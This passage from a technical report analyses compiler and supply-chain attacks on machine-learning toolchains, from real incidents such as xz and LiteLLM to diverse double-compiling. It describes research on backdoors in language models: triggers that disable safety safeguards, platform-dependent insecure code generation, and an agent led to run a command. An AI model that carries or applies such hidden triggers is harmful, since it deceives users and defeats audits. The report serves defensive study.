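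An attacker who wants to stay in ptxas would have to tamper with it again for each release, either at NVIDIA or on the way to the user, for instance in the package channel from which Triton's setup script downloads it. Because a tampered ptxas does not copy itself into the next release, it is an ordinary supply-chain compromise. It can still do serious damage, and the kernels it has already compiled remain in Triton's cache and in finished programs after the user installs a clean ptxas.

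A self-copying backdoor could still reach ptxas from the tools that build it. NVIDIA's build machines must have a compiler and a linker for CPU programs, and probably utilities such as strip. A backdoor that reproduced itself in one of these could insert a payload into ptxas, as Thompson's compiler did with the login program. Every new build of ptxas would then contain the payload, and the attacker would not need to access NVIDIA's systems again. The same applies to cicc, tileiras, the compiler in the driver, and nvlink, which links only GPU code and so does not link itself.

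All of this is reasoning from the conditions. Nobody outside NVIDIA can check how the company builds ptxas, and the argument has some exceptions.

One route comes from the looser reading of the conditions. On a user's computer, ptxas runs with the permissions of the person or program that starts it, so a tampered copy could alter other files, including the C++ compiler. NVIDIA needs an assembler to compile the kernels in cuBLAS, and if it runs the current ptxas on the machine that builds the next version, a tampered copy might insert the backdoor into that version directly. A build system that isolates each build would block this route. NixOS does this by excluding every program that the build recipe does not list. The claim that ptxas cannot carry a backdoor forward therefore holds for its work as an assembler, but whether it could do so by altering other files depends on how well NVIDIA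 isolates its builds.

Repackaging creates another exception. A Linux distribution that offers NVIDIA's programs may have to run patchelf on them so that they can find their libraries. An infected patchelf could then tamper with each new ptxas, even if NVIDIA had shipped a clean copy. A difference between the installed file and NVIDIA's original would not prove tampering, because an uninfected patchelf also changes the file. In this case, the backdoor alters ptxas but reproduces itself through patchelf.

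XLA, a compiler for neural networks, can end up among the ancestors of Clang, a general-purpose compiler, through an optional LLVM feature called MLGO. MLGO uses a small neural network to make some of the optimiser's decisions, such as which functions to merge into the code that calls them. Builders who switch it on can have TensorFlow use XLA to compile the trained network into CPU code in advance, and then link that code into Clang. A tampered XLA could add a backdoor to that code, and the resulting Clang could later compile XLA. Ordinary builds of LLVM leave MLGO out, and ptxas has no part in it because the network runs on the CPU. Language models that write compiler code might give a backdoor in GPU code a similar route into a compiler, though people can read the source code these models write.

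Despite these exceptions, a defender worried about self-copying backdoors should check the CPU compilers, linkers and utilities first, even when the final target is GPU code. Each release of ptxas still needs its own check, because even if the CPU toolchain is clean, somebody may have changed the ptxas source code or replaced the finished file.

### Attacks on real build systems

None of the best-known attacks on build systems is a full trusting-trust attack. This is only weak evidence that no such attack exists, since the known attacks were found mostly because they did something noticeable.

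Induc, a virus from 2009, comes closest to a backdoor that copies itself from one build tool to the next. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) says that Thompson's lecture appears to have influenced the virus. Induc attacked Delphi, a programming system for Windows. When an infected program ran on a computer with one of four older versions of Delphi, the virus replaced a compiled file in Delphi's standard library. Delphi then put the virus into every program it compiled there, even though the programmers' source code was clean, and those programs carried it to other programmers' computers.

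According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus got into popular software such as the AIMP media player and the QIP messaging client. It also turned up in Brazilian programs for stealing bank data, whose makers had evidently compiled them with infected copies of Delphi. Some security companies had put infected programs on their lists of safe software. However, Induc spread between computers by changing a library file and did not depend on anyone rebuilding Delphi. A clean installation of Delphi would have removed it until the next infected program ran.

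XcodeGhost (2015) changed a compiler's surroundings in much the same way but did not copy itself. Xcode, Apple's developer kit, was a download of nearly 3 GB, and Apple's servers could be slow from China, so some developers there got it from a file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that someone had uploaded altered installers for versions 6.1 to 6.4. The altered copies of Xcode added code to every iPhone app built with them, and this code sent information about the phone to the attacker.

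Apps infected with XcodeGhost did not infect other copies of Xcode, so each developer had to download a bad copy. Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) first reported 39 infected apps and then nearly 3,500 by some counts. At least two of them passed Apple's review. Checking Apple's digital signature on the Xcode installer would have revealed the extra files.

Attackers added a backdoor to Orion, a product of the network-management software maker SolarWinds, without changing the compiler or the stored source code. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the program they placed on the company's build server in 2020. Every second, SUNSPOT looked for an Orion build. When it found one, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version before the compiler read it, and restored the original afterwards. It also checked that the replacement matched the expected file, because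 a failed build might have led the developers to investigate.

As with a trusting-trust attack, reading the source code would not have revealed SUNSPOT, but a rebuild from that source on another machine would have produced a different binary and exposed it. SUNSPOT stayed on the server through a scheduled task that started it whenever the machine booted, rather than passing from one build to the next.

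The 2024 backdoor in xz was in the published source archives. xz is a widely used compression program, and one of the utilities that NixOS relies on prebuilt copies of before building them from source. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data, in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) reports that another part was in the release archives but not in the public repository. The release's own build steps activated the backdoor, so compiling xz from the published archive gave no protection. Each compromised build needed malicious code in the archive, so building from a clean archive would have removed the backdoor.

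### Attacks on machine-learning packages

Attackers have also targeted the packages that machine-learning developers install, and in one case they replaced a GPU compiler. PyTorch (2022) reported that somebody had uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's own index used that name for its package of the Triton compiler, but the standard installer installed the PyPI copy instead. People who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 got the fake package.

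When a program loaded Triton, the false package collected SSH keys, environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory and sent them to the attacker. Nothing in PyTorch's account suggests that the package changed any kernels, but during those five days the attacker could have delivered an altered compiler instead. That compiler would not have copied itself, for the reasons that apply to Triton in general.

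Other attackers changed the way a project built its package. Ultralytics makes a popular computer-vision library. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that in December 2024, attackers tampered with a cache of files that the project's automated builds reused, and the official build then produced packages containing malicious code, which Nesbitt identifies as a cryptocurrency miner. Public records correctly showed that the packages came from the project's own build workflow. Like a bootstrap seed, a cache can let an earlier build influence a later one. Here, though, the attackers had planted the files themselves, and the malicious packages did not plant them again.

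The clearest case from 2026 is LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call language models from many providers. According to LiteLLM (2026), the company's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version that stole credentials on 21 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May and never revoked. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' access tokens, then made the pipeline take its source code from "Berri-AI" instead of the real owner, "BerriAI".

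LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to speed up releases, so an attacker with two stolen tokens could start the release with one and approve it with the other. The package's signature was genuine but gave no protection, because it showed only which pipeline had built the file.

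Nesbitt attributes two other attacks that year to stolen or leaked upload tokens: an earlier malicious release of LiteLLM in March and one of the training library Lightning in April. Such tokens let attackers publish a release without tampering with a build. Nesbitt says that attackers poisoned a build cache to compromise Mistral's Python package in May, while Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's device. Both link it to Mini Shai-Hulud, an automated worm that affected more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, according to LiteLLM.

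Worms of this family copy themselves by a different route. Malka and colleagues explain that the original Shai-Hulud stole a developer's credentials and used them to publish altered versions of that developer's other packages. Anyone could read the malicious code, and rebuilding a package from its clean original source removed it.

| Incident | What the attacker changed | Did it copy itself? | What kept it going |
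|---|---|---|---|
| Induc, 2009 | a library file of the Delphi compiler | yes, from computer to computer through compiled programs | infected programs reaching more programmers |
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | installers for Apple's Xcode | no | downloads of the altered installers |
| SUNSPOT, 2020 | one source file, during the build | no | a scheduled task on the build server |
| torchtriton, 2022 | the package that arrived under a trusted name | no | new installations |
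| xz, 2024 | release archives and test files | no | malicious code in each new release |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | a cache that the build reused | no | the poisoned cache, then a stolen token |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, 2026 | published packages | yes, from package to package | stolen credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | the source that the pipeline built from | no | two stolen tokens |

How long these attacks lasted depended heavily on how much they did. A researcher reported the October LiteLLM release within half an hour, and PyPI blocked it in under two hours. Induc spread from at least the end of 2008 until a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified it in August 2009. Securelist attributes the delay to Induc doing nothing except copy itself, which gave antivirus programs nothing to detect. Later versions were more conspicuous, and ESET's *The Induc Virus is back!* (2011) describes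 one with a seriously malicious payload. Like the original Induc, a backdoor that passed between copies of a compiler or of `strip` would give antivirus programs nothing to detect until its owner used the payload.

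## What could a hostile compiler do to a model?

A hostile compiler could steal data from the machine it runs on, plant a backdoor in a finished model, or quietly degrade a model during training. The evidence is strongest for data theft, because attackers have already stolen data through the packages that machine-learning developers install. Researchers have used a compiler to plant backdoors, but only in experiments. The evidence that a compiler could sabotage training is indirect and comes from studies of faulty hardware.

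### Theft from the host machine

An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to steal files. A tampered copy of Triton, XLA or ptxas can usually read the files of the user who started the job, including access keys and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The fake torchtriton package stole keys and files this way in 2022. A compiler can also add data-stealing code to the programs it builds, as altered copies of Xcode did to iPhone apps.

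GPU kernels are less useful to a thief. They process the weights and the training data, but a kernel ordinarily has no network connection, so a program on the host would have to send the data out. The weights are also bulky, since a model with 100 billion of them takes up 200 GB at two bytes each, while an access key fits in a few hundred bytes. An organisation can prevent most such theft by cutting its training machines off from the internet, but that does not stop a compiler from changing the model itself.

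### A backdoor inserted during compilation

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a model. They altered TVM, an open-source compiler that turns a trained model into a program for a particular device. The compiled model behaves normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, in which case it gives an output the attacker chose in advance.

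*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, links the attack to Thompson's lecture. Thompson's compiler looked for the login program, while a compiler with ImpNet recognises the type of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model, and adds a trigger suited to it. Unlike Thompson's attack, ImpNet does not copy itself into the next version of the compiler.

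The trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker picks a secret string *s* of *M* zeros and ones. The backdoor activates if the input *x* contains, after some position Δ, a stretch in which one value *A* appears exactly where *s* has a one:

*x*[*i* + Δ] = *A* if and only if *s*[*i*] = 1, for *i* = 1, …, *M*

In text, *A* can be the word "and", so the secret is the spacing between "and"s. The attacker can write almost anything in the gaps. In one example, a model that screens text for harmful content flagged a passage threatening to blow up buses and trains, but passed a similar passage whose "and"s had the right spacing. With seven "and"s and gaps of up to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. In images, the trigger shifts the colours in a 10-by-10-pixel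 patch by the smallest possible step, which nobody can see, and there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

The altered TVM adds the backdoor to its graph IR, the form in which the compiler represents the whole model, before translating it into more detailed forms. The added code computes a number *d*, which is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not, and uses multiplication to choose between the real output *y* and the attacker's output *y*\*. The effect is

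output = (1 − *d*) × *y* + *d* × *y*\*

In the tests the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall at all.

Checks on the training data, weights or architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) cannot find this backdoor, because it does not exist until the model is compiled. Retraining does not remove it, since the compiler adds it again. Testing the compiled model would reveal it only if a tester happened to use the secret pattern.

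Only the compiled binary contains evidence of the attack. Clifford and colleagues decompiled one and found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000, along with function names that hinted at their purpose. But they knew what they were looking for, and an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove the names. They consider detection from the binary intractable in general. Running the model a second time with slight random noise in the input would break these triggers, but it doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger might survive the noise.

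ImpNet needs a compiler that processes the whole model, from input to output. XLA does, but ptxas compiles kernels and normally has access to neither the user's prompt nor the model's answer. Clifford and colleagues note that compiling each layer separately would hinder the attack, but that an attacker might get around this by copying the trigger into an unimportant part of each layer's output, where the next layer could detect it. ImpNet's design therefore suggests that a graph compiler is the more convenient place for this kind of backdoor, but the researchers tested only TVM.

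They also tested only classifiers. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) extended the idea to language models. Without using a compiler, they edited a model's computational graph so that a trigger switches off its safeguards against harmful output. Graph compilers routinely rewrite the same kind of graph, so a hostile one could presumably make the same edit.

### Why rounding depends on order

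Later researchers found that an attacker may not need to tamper with the compiler, because of the way computers round. A computer stores fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds the result of each step. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

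A matrix multiplication often adds thousands of products for each entry, and the tile size and the way threads share the work determine the order in which the GPU adds them. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1. NVIDIA's A100 returned about 0.99999994 and its H100 about 0.99999905, because the software selected a different kernel for each chip.

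Compilers cause such differences whenever they merge operations or calculate constants in advance. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured how large the differences are in ordinary models. They ran 100 random test inputs through image classifiers before and after compilation. The outputs always differed, but by less than one part in a million, and the predicted category never changed. Developers have therefore had good reason to treat compilation as harmless.

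### Backdoors that an honest compiler switches on

Chen and colleagues then built models in which that tiny difference decides the answer. The attacker here is the model's supplier, who publishes it for others to download. The victim tests the model, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler. The compiled model then assigns the attacker's chosen category to any image that carries the attacker's trigger, a small patch in one corner.

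The method splits the network in two at an activation layer, which in a common design passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It has three steps:

- The attacker adjusts the patch until it produces unusually large values just before the activation layer.
- The attacker compares those values in the original and the compiled model, and looks for places where the compiled value is consistently a little higher. A threshold set between the two and subtracted from both leaves a negative number in the original model and a positive one in the compiled model.
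- The attacker trains the rest of the network to give the chosen category when the positive signal gets through and the correct category otherwise.

The rounding difference thus determines whether the activation layer passes a signal, which the later layers amplify. For images without the patch, the values stay below the threshold in both versions.

The experiment covered six image classifiers, three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two hardware platforms, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Chen and colleagues summarise the success rate after compilation as 100%, but it ranged from 96.6% to 100% across the 36 combinations, with only four below 99.8%. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's category about as often as expected by chance.

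Four established backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the models roughly the same scores as clean models. They scanned the models before compilation, when the patch has no effect, so their failure reflects the timing of the scan more than a weakness in the detectors. A detector might do better on the compiled model, though some detectors need access to model internals that a compiled program does not provide.

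Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and searched for inputs to which each model gave almost equal scores for two categories. Compilation can change the model's prediction for such an input from one category to the other. They then replaced as much of the input as they could with random values while the prediction still flipped at least 80% of the time. They found a working trigger for 31 of the 100 models.

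This result shows that compilation can change the decisions of widely used models. But it gives little reason to think that ordinary users run into the triggers, which cover much of the image and which the researchers had to compute.

An attacker can also target a single compiler. One version of the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and stayed at chance level in the other five set-ups. Reordering a sum is a legitimate optimisation, so a hostile compiler could use a different order for one customer to switch on a backdoor in weights supplied by an accomplice. The machine code would contain nothing that looked malicious. Chen and colleagues did not test this combination, but their result makes it plausible.

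### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Möller and colleagues used the choice of GPU as the trigger. They tested three image classifiers on five NVIDIA set-ups, including an A100 divided by virtualisation. They picked an image in advance and adjusted the weights until the image lay close to the model's decision boundary. Then they tried hundreds of tiny changes, such as flipping five bits in the weights, until the model classified the image differently on two GPUs. Average success rates were 94% or higher, except where two set-ups gave bit-identical results, which left no difference to exploit.

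These backdoors work only for images that the attacker chose in advance, and the success rate drops as the number of images grows. They are also easy to destroy, since a single step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of them working. Chen and colleagues found their own backdoors harder to destroy, with success rates between about 5% and 24% after retraining, still above chance.

### Language models

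Three demonstrations in 2026 extended this work to language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, used models with 1 to 3 billion weights and PyTorch's unmodified compiler. Their design resembles that of Chen and colleagues. When the Inductor component generated the kernels, the backdoor worked in about 90% of cases on average. One weakness is that someone who can only type a prompt could not easily supply the trigger, which is a set of numbers fed directly into the model's first layer.

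*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger in the prompt. The researchers added two small sets of weights to Qwen3, an open-weight language model. The first set magnifies rounding differences between platforms into a stable signal at the point where the model's reply begins. The second changes the model's behaviour according to that signal. Given identical prompts, the resulting model was about three times as likely to write code with exploitable flaws on the target platform as elsewhere. Its scores on standard tests remained similar across platforms, so an auditor with different hardware would probably have approved it.

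*Weight2Shell* (November 2026), by the security company CertiK, moved from altering a model's text to altering an agent's action. Researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a modified Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran from identical weight files on an NVIDIA A100. CertiK had trained the model to request a command and then to suppress the request, and the suppression worked only on the A100.

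CertiK's example relies on how chips handle extremely small numbers rather than on the order of sums. The researchers doubled 4,096 such numbers, each 2⁻¹³⁰ or its negative. The A100 got every product right, while the Mac returned zero every time. Rounding such numbers to zero is also an ordinary compiler option for GPU code, so a change in build settings could create a similar difference on the same chip.

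| Study | Models | What the attacker changes | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford and colleagues | image and text classifiers | the compiler | a secret pattern in the input |
| Chen and colleagues | image classifiers, and two small text models | the weights | compilation, plus a patch or added text |
| Möller and colleagues | image classifiers | the weights | the GPU, for images chosen in advance |
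| Wang and colleagues | language models, 1–3 billion weights | the weights | compilation, plus numbers added to the input |
| Loose and colleagues | language models, 4 and 8 billion weights | the weights | the platform alone |
| CertiK | language model, 14 billion weights | the weights | the platform, shown with a greeting |

### Sabotage through faulty arithmetic

At each training step, kernels calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, and the training program updates the weights. An arithmetic error at one step can affect all later steps. A hostile compiler could introduce such errors, for example by making a kernel drop a few terms of a sum. The model might then learn more slowly or end up worse, and its developers would have many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting the compiler.

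The closest evidence comes from silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to this problem. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

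Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for such faults, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. The worst machine got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation, while others made no errors there. The error in the gradient at any single step never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's size.

When the errors were left to accumulate, the models on the faulty machines drifted towards different weights. Their loss, the measure of prediction error that developers watch during training, stayed close to that of the models on healthy machines, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, mostly went well, but on some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in some cases the weights were ruined.

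A small error can do more damage than a large one. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. A saboteur would presumably look for small errors whose damage lasts.

The usual defences against faulty chips would not stop a hostile compiler. Ma and colleagues could recognise a fault because the healthy machine, running the same compiled code, gave a different answer. If the compiler had produced a bad kernel, both machines would have made the same mistake and their answers would have matched, much as a backdoored compiler passes the test of rebuilding itself. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) recommends repeating the latest training step when an update looks harmful. That helps with a temporary hardware fault, but a bad kernel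 would repeat its error. Catching it would require checking the kernel against a result from independent software.

A hostile compiler would also affect every machine in a training run at once, whereas a defective chip affects only one. It could make its errors consistent instead of random and confine them to particular layers or stages of training. Sabotage could therefore be more harmful and harder to notice than the faults in these studies, but this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

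This research deals with hardware faults and describes no deliberate sabotage. It also includes no training run that a miscompiled kernel is known to have damaged. Wang and colleagues mention that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have reported numerical mismatches between compiled and uncompiled models in large deployments. Those reports confirm that the differences occur at scale, but they don't show that a compiler harmed training. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully sabotaged model would look like one that had simply turned out worse than hoped.

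### How far the results apply to frontier training

The backdoors that depend on rounding mainly endanger people who download models. The attacker has to write the weights, and a company that trains its own model from scratch does not start from a stranger's weights. Training also changes the weights at every step, which would tend to destroy a backdoor that depends on finely balanced weights.

Conditions in a large deployment are less predictable too. Möller and colleagues built their attacks with one input at a time, as did Loose and colleagues, but commercial services process many inputs together, which changes the order in which numbers are added. When Möller and colleagues varied the number of inputs, some backdoors stopped working and others were almost unaffected. Model size seems to be a smaller obstacle, since demonstrations quickly moved from small image classifiers to a language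 model with 14 billion weights.

ImpNet's approach should carry over better to large models, because it depends on neither the weights nor a balance of rounding errors. A compiler that can add a few operations to a small model's graph can add them to a large model's graph. But the attack is fragile, as Thompson's was, because the hostile compiler has to keep recognising where input enters the model and output leaves it, even though frontier developers often rewrite their models and kernels.

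ImpNet inserts a backdoor when somebody compiles a model for use, so recompiling the same weights with a clean compiler removes it. A compiler that planted a backdoor during training would do more lasting harm, because the backdoor would be in the weights and would persist even on machines with a clean toolchain. Clifford and colleagues point out that compilation for training is also open to attack, but neither they nor the researchers who followed them built such an attack.

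## How does diverse double-compiling work, and what does it prove?

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) rebuilds a compiler through a second, independent compiler, because comparing a compiler with its own rebuild cannot expose a trusting-trust attack. If the result matches the original binary bit for bit, and certain assumptions hold, the original does what its source code specifies and nothing more.

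Henry Spencer suggested the test in 1998, in a very short post to a mailing list on open-source software. He got the idea from a 1970 book's exercise for finding compiler bugs. Others had already proposed cleaning a suspect compiler by passing its source through a different one, but they had not noted that the result could be identical to the original if the original had not been tampered with. The exact match lets outsiders check a binary that people already use, so that users don't all have to rebuild the compiler for themselves.

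For several years people mentioned the idea, but as far as anyone knew, no one had tried it. When it came up on GCC's mailing list in 2004, one programmer wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), first published in 2005, named the technique and reported its first public demonstration. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extended the technique to more kinds of compiler, added a formal proof and tested three more compilers.

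### The two compilations

Wheeler uses these symbols:

- c_A is the compiler under test, a binary that may contain a backdoor.
- s_A is the source code from which somebody supposedly built c_A.
- c_P is the parent, the compiler binary that supposedly built c_A, and s_P is the parent's source code.
- c_T is the trusted compiler, a different compiler that the auditor has good reason to think carries nothing that would affect the test.

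The auditor compiles twice (compile(*s*, *b*) is the earlier *c(s, b)* written out in full):

stage1 = compile(s_P, c_T)

stage2 = compile(s_A, stage1)

The auditor then checks whether stage2 is bit-for-bit identical to c_A. Neither compilation runs c_A or c_P, so a backdoor in either binary cannot alter the output.

Two compilations are needed because different compilers choose different instructions for the same source code, so compile(s_A, c_T) would differ from c_A even if everyone involved were honest. The second compilation removes this difference.

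Wheeler explains why with a small C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another binary. The binaries stage1 and c_P are translations of s_P made by different compilers, so they differ in their bytes, and perhaps in speed, but carry out the same procedure. Given the same input, s_A, they must produce the same output. The output of c_P is c_A and the output of stage1 is stage2, so c_A and stage2 should be identical.

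Suppose that c_P contains a backdoor that is absent from s_P, and that c_P inserted this backdoor into c_A. The trusted compiler built stage1 from s_P alone, so stage1 has no backdoor to insert. The backdoor is in c_A but not in stage2, so the comparison fails.

A self-hosting compiler is often its own parent in this sense, because its developers compile the same source twice before releasing it. Then s_P = s_A, and the auditor has only one set of source code to compile and review. Wheeler's first paper covered only this case. The general version also works when the parent is an older release or a different compiler. It can also handle a loop, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java that build each other.

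### The regeneration check

Before trying DDC, the auditor should compile s_A with c_P, as was supposedly done to produce c_A, and check whether the result is c_A. For a compiler that is its own parent, this means checking that compile(s_A, c_A) = c_A.

This regeneration check tests whether the original tools can reproduce the original binary. Wheeler compares it to the control in an experiment. If it fails, the auditor is missing some information that affects the build, such as a compiler option, a library version or a directory name. DDC would fail for the same reason, and the auditor might mistake that failure for an attack. Wheeler found that the check often fails in practice because organisations do not record everything that went into a build. Passing the check is no evidence that a compiler is free of backdoors, since Thompson's compiler would pass it too.

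### A worked example

Auditors usually compare hashes instead of the files themselves. Real hashes have 40 or more characters, but four made-up ones are enough for an example.

Suppose a compiler is its own parent. Its clean binary has the hash 3f7a, and a backdoored version has the hash 9c21. If a clean trusted compiler compiles the source code, the stage1 binary has the hash b805. If the trusted compiler is corrupted, it recognises the source code and adds the same backdoor, producing a stage1 binary with the hash d44e, which then puts the backdoor into stage2.

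| Case | c_A | stage1 | stage2 | Result | Is the result right about c_A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compilers clean | 3f7a | b805 | 3f7a | match | yes |
| c_A corrupted | 9c21 | b805 | 3f7a | mismatch | yes, it exposes the backdoor |
| c_T corrupted | 3f7a | d44e | 9c21 | mismatch | no, c_A is clean |
| Both corrupted in the same way | 9c21 | d44e | 9c21 | match | no, it misses the backdoor |

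The regeneration check passes in all four cases. When only one compiler is corrupt, the auditor sees the hashes 3f7a and 9c21 and knows that something is wrong, but cannot tell from the hashes alone which compiler is corrupt.

DDC misses the backdoor only if both corrupted compilers lead to the same bytes. If the two backdoors accepted different secret passwords, for instance, stage2 would differ from c_A and the auditor would have a reason to investigate. A trusted compiler with a backdoor aimed at some other program would not affect the result, because it would still produce b805.

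### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler's formal argument consists of three proofs. The main one shows that if stage2 equals c_A, then c_A corresponds exactly to s_A. Another shows that honest compilers can pass this test, because stage2 and c_A must be equal when nobody has tampered with anything and the build is repeatable. The third supports this second result by showing that the parent binary corresponds to its source if an earlier compiler translated that source correctly.

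He wrote the assumptions in first-order logic, a standard formal language, and used the program Prover9 to find the proofs. A separate program checked every step, and another confirmed that the assumptions do not contradict each other. The main proof is only 19 lines long. There is little reason to doubt the logic, so the conclusion in any real case depends on whether the assumptions are true.

| Assumption | What depends on it | What happens if it is false |
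|---|---|---|
| c_T translates s_P correctly | both results | An accidental error will usually cause a false alarm. A backdoor with the same effect as the one in c_A causes a match and stays hidden. |
| A correct build of s_P translates s_A correctly | a match as proof | The binaries can match while sharing a fault, or a backdoor, that s_P openly contains. |
| The auditor has genuine copies of every file, and the machines used do not interfere with the builds or the comparison | both results | An attacker can fake a match, for example by replacing stage2 with a copy of c_A. |
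| The compiler that s_P describes gives the same output for s_A every time, on every machine involved | an honest compiler passing | The binaries differ although nobody has tampered with them. |
| c_P corresponds to s_P | an honest compiler passing | The binaries differ. This is how DDC detects a backdoor inherited from the parent. |
| c_P built c_A from s_A, with the recorded settings | an honest compiler passing | The binaries differ, because somebody replaced c_A or because the records are wrong. |

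A mismatch therefore proves that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't show which. c_A may still be faithful to its source, because somebody may have appended unused bytes to it or built it from the same source with another honest compiler.

The requirement for repeatable output is easy to break by accident. Some compilers use random numbers to choose between equally good optimisations, and some sort their output by memory addresses that change from run to run. Source code can also rely on behaviour that its language does not guarantee. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number and adds one. Every correct compiler makes a program that turns 5 into 6, but the results may differ for 2,147,483,648, because standard C guarantees only 16 bits for an ordinary integer. If a compiler's source code relies on such behaviour, two untampered builds of it may produce different binaries.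 Only the compiler described by s_P has to produce repeatable output. The trusted compiler may produce a different stage1 every time, as long as each one behaves correctly.

### Wheeler's three demonstrations

Wheeler's first subject was tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The regeneration check passed, but the DDC result did not match. After much effort he traced the mismatch to two innocent faults in tcc:

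- It mishandled a conversion between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers. As a result, a tcc built by GCC used three-byte forms of certain instructions where a tcc built by tcc used six-byte forms that did the same thing.
- It stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and never set the last two. For the number zero, one build wrote twelve zero bytes and the other wrote eleven zeros followed by the value c9.

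He patched both faults, and the binaries then matched. To cover the unpatched version, he inspected the few lines he had changed and compiled once more. The experiment was a fair test of whether the method works, but weak evidence that tcc had no backdoor. GCC had also built the first tcc in the series, so a backdoor in GCC could have affected both of the binaries he compared.

Among Wheeler's demonstrations, only the Lisp one involved a real self-copying backdoor. Wolfgang Goerigk had published two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code, and both translated a factorial program into the same instructions. But when the corrupted compiler translated a harmless stand-in for a login program, it changed "CORRECT" in the program's message to "INCORRECT".

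Wheeler adapted the pair of compilers to Common Lisp and used CLISP, an existing Common Lisp system, as the trusted compiler. The DDC result was identical to the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. A line-by-line comparison showed what the corrupted compiler had added, including copies of the login program and of the compiler's own source code. These compilers are tiny and their output is readable text, so the backdoor was much easier to identify than it would be in a large compiler's machine code.

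Wheeler used GCC to test whether DDC works on a large compiler. His colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to apply DDC to the copies of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. He could not reproduce them, even with help from a Red Hat engineer, because Fedora had not kept all the necessary information. Wheeler therefore built a fresh binary of GCC's C compiler from the public source code and tested that, using Intel's closed-source compiler, icc, as the trusted compiler. He settled for an old version of GCC, 3.0.4, because icc gave errors on several newer ones.

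GCC recorded the full path of its build directory in the finished binary, so both builds had to use the same path. The build instructions also used an outdated form of a standard Unix command that current systems rejected.

The third problem took much longer to find. GCC's documentation described a build in which each new compiler recompiled the whole program, but the build instructions skipped one library, libiberty, and copied the old version instead. The finished compiler therefore contained code generated by two compilers. The copied library came from icc in the DDC build and from Fedora's GCC in the original. Wheeler changed the instructions to rebuild the library too, and the compilers produced by the two builds then matched bit for bit.

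The match shows that DDC can work on a large compiler in commercial use. It is much weaker evidence about whether the copies of GCC on people's computers were clean, because Wheeler tested a binary he had made for the purpose. He also excluded GCC's assembler and linker, the C library and the operating system from the test.

### Later uses on Go and OCaml

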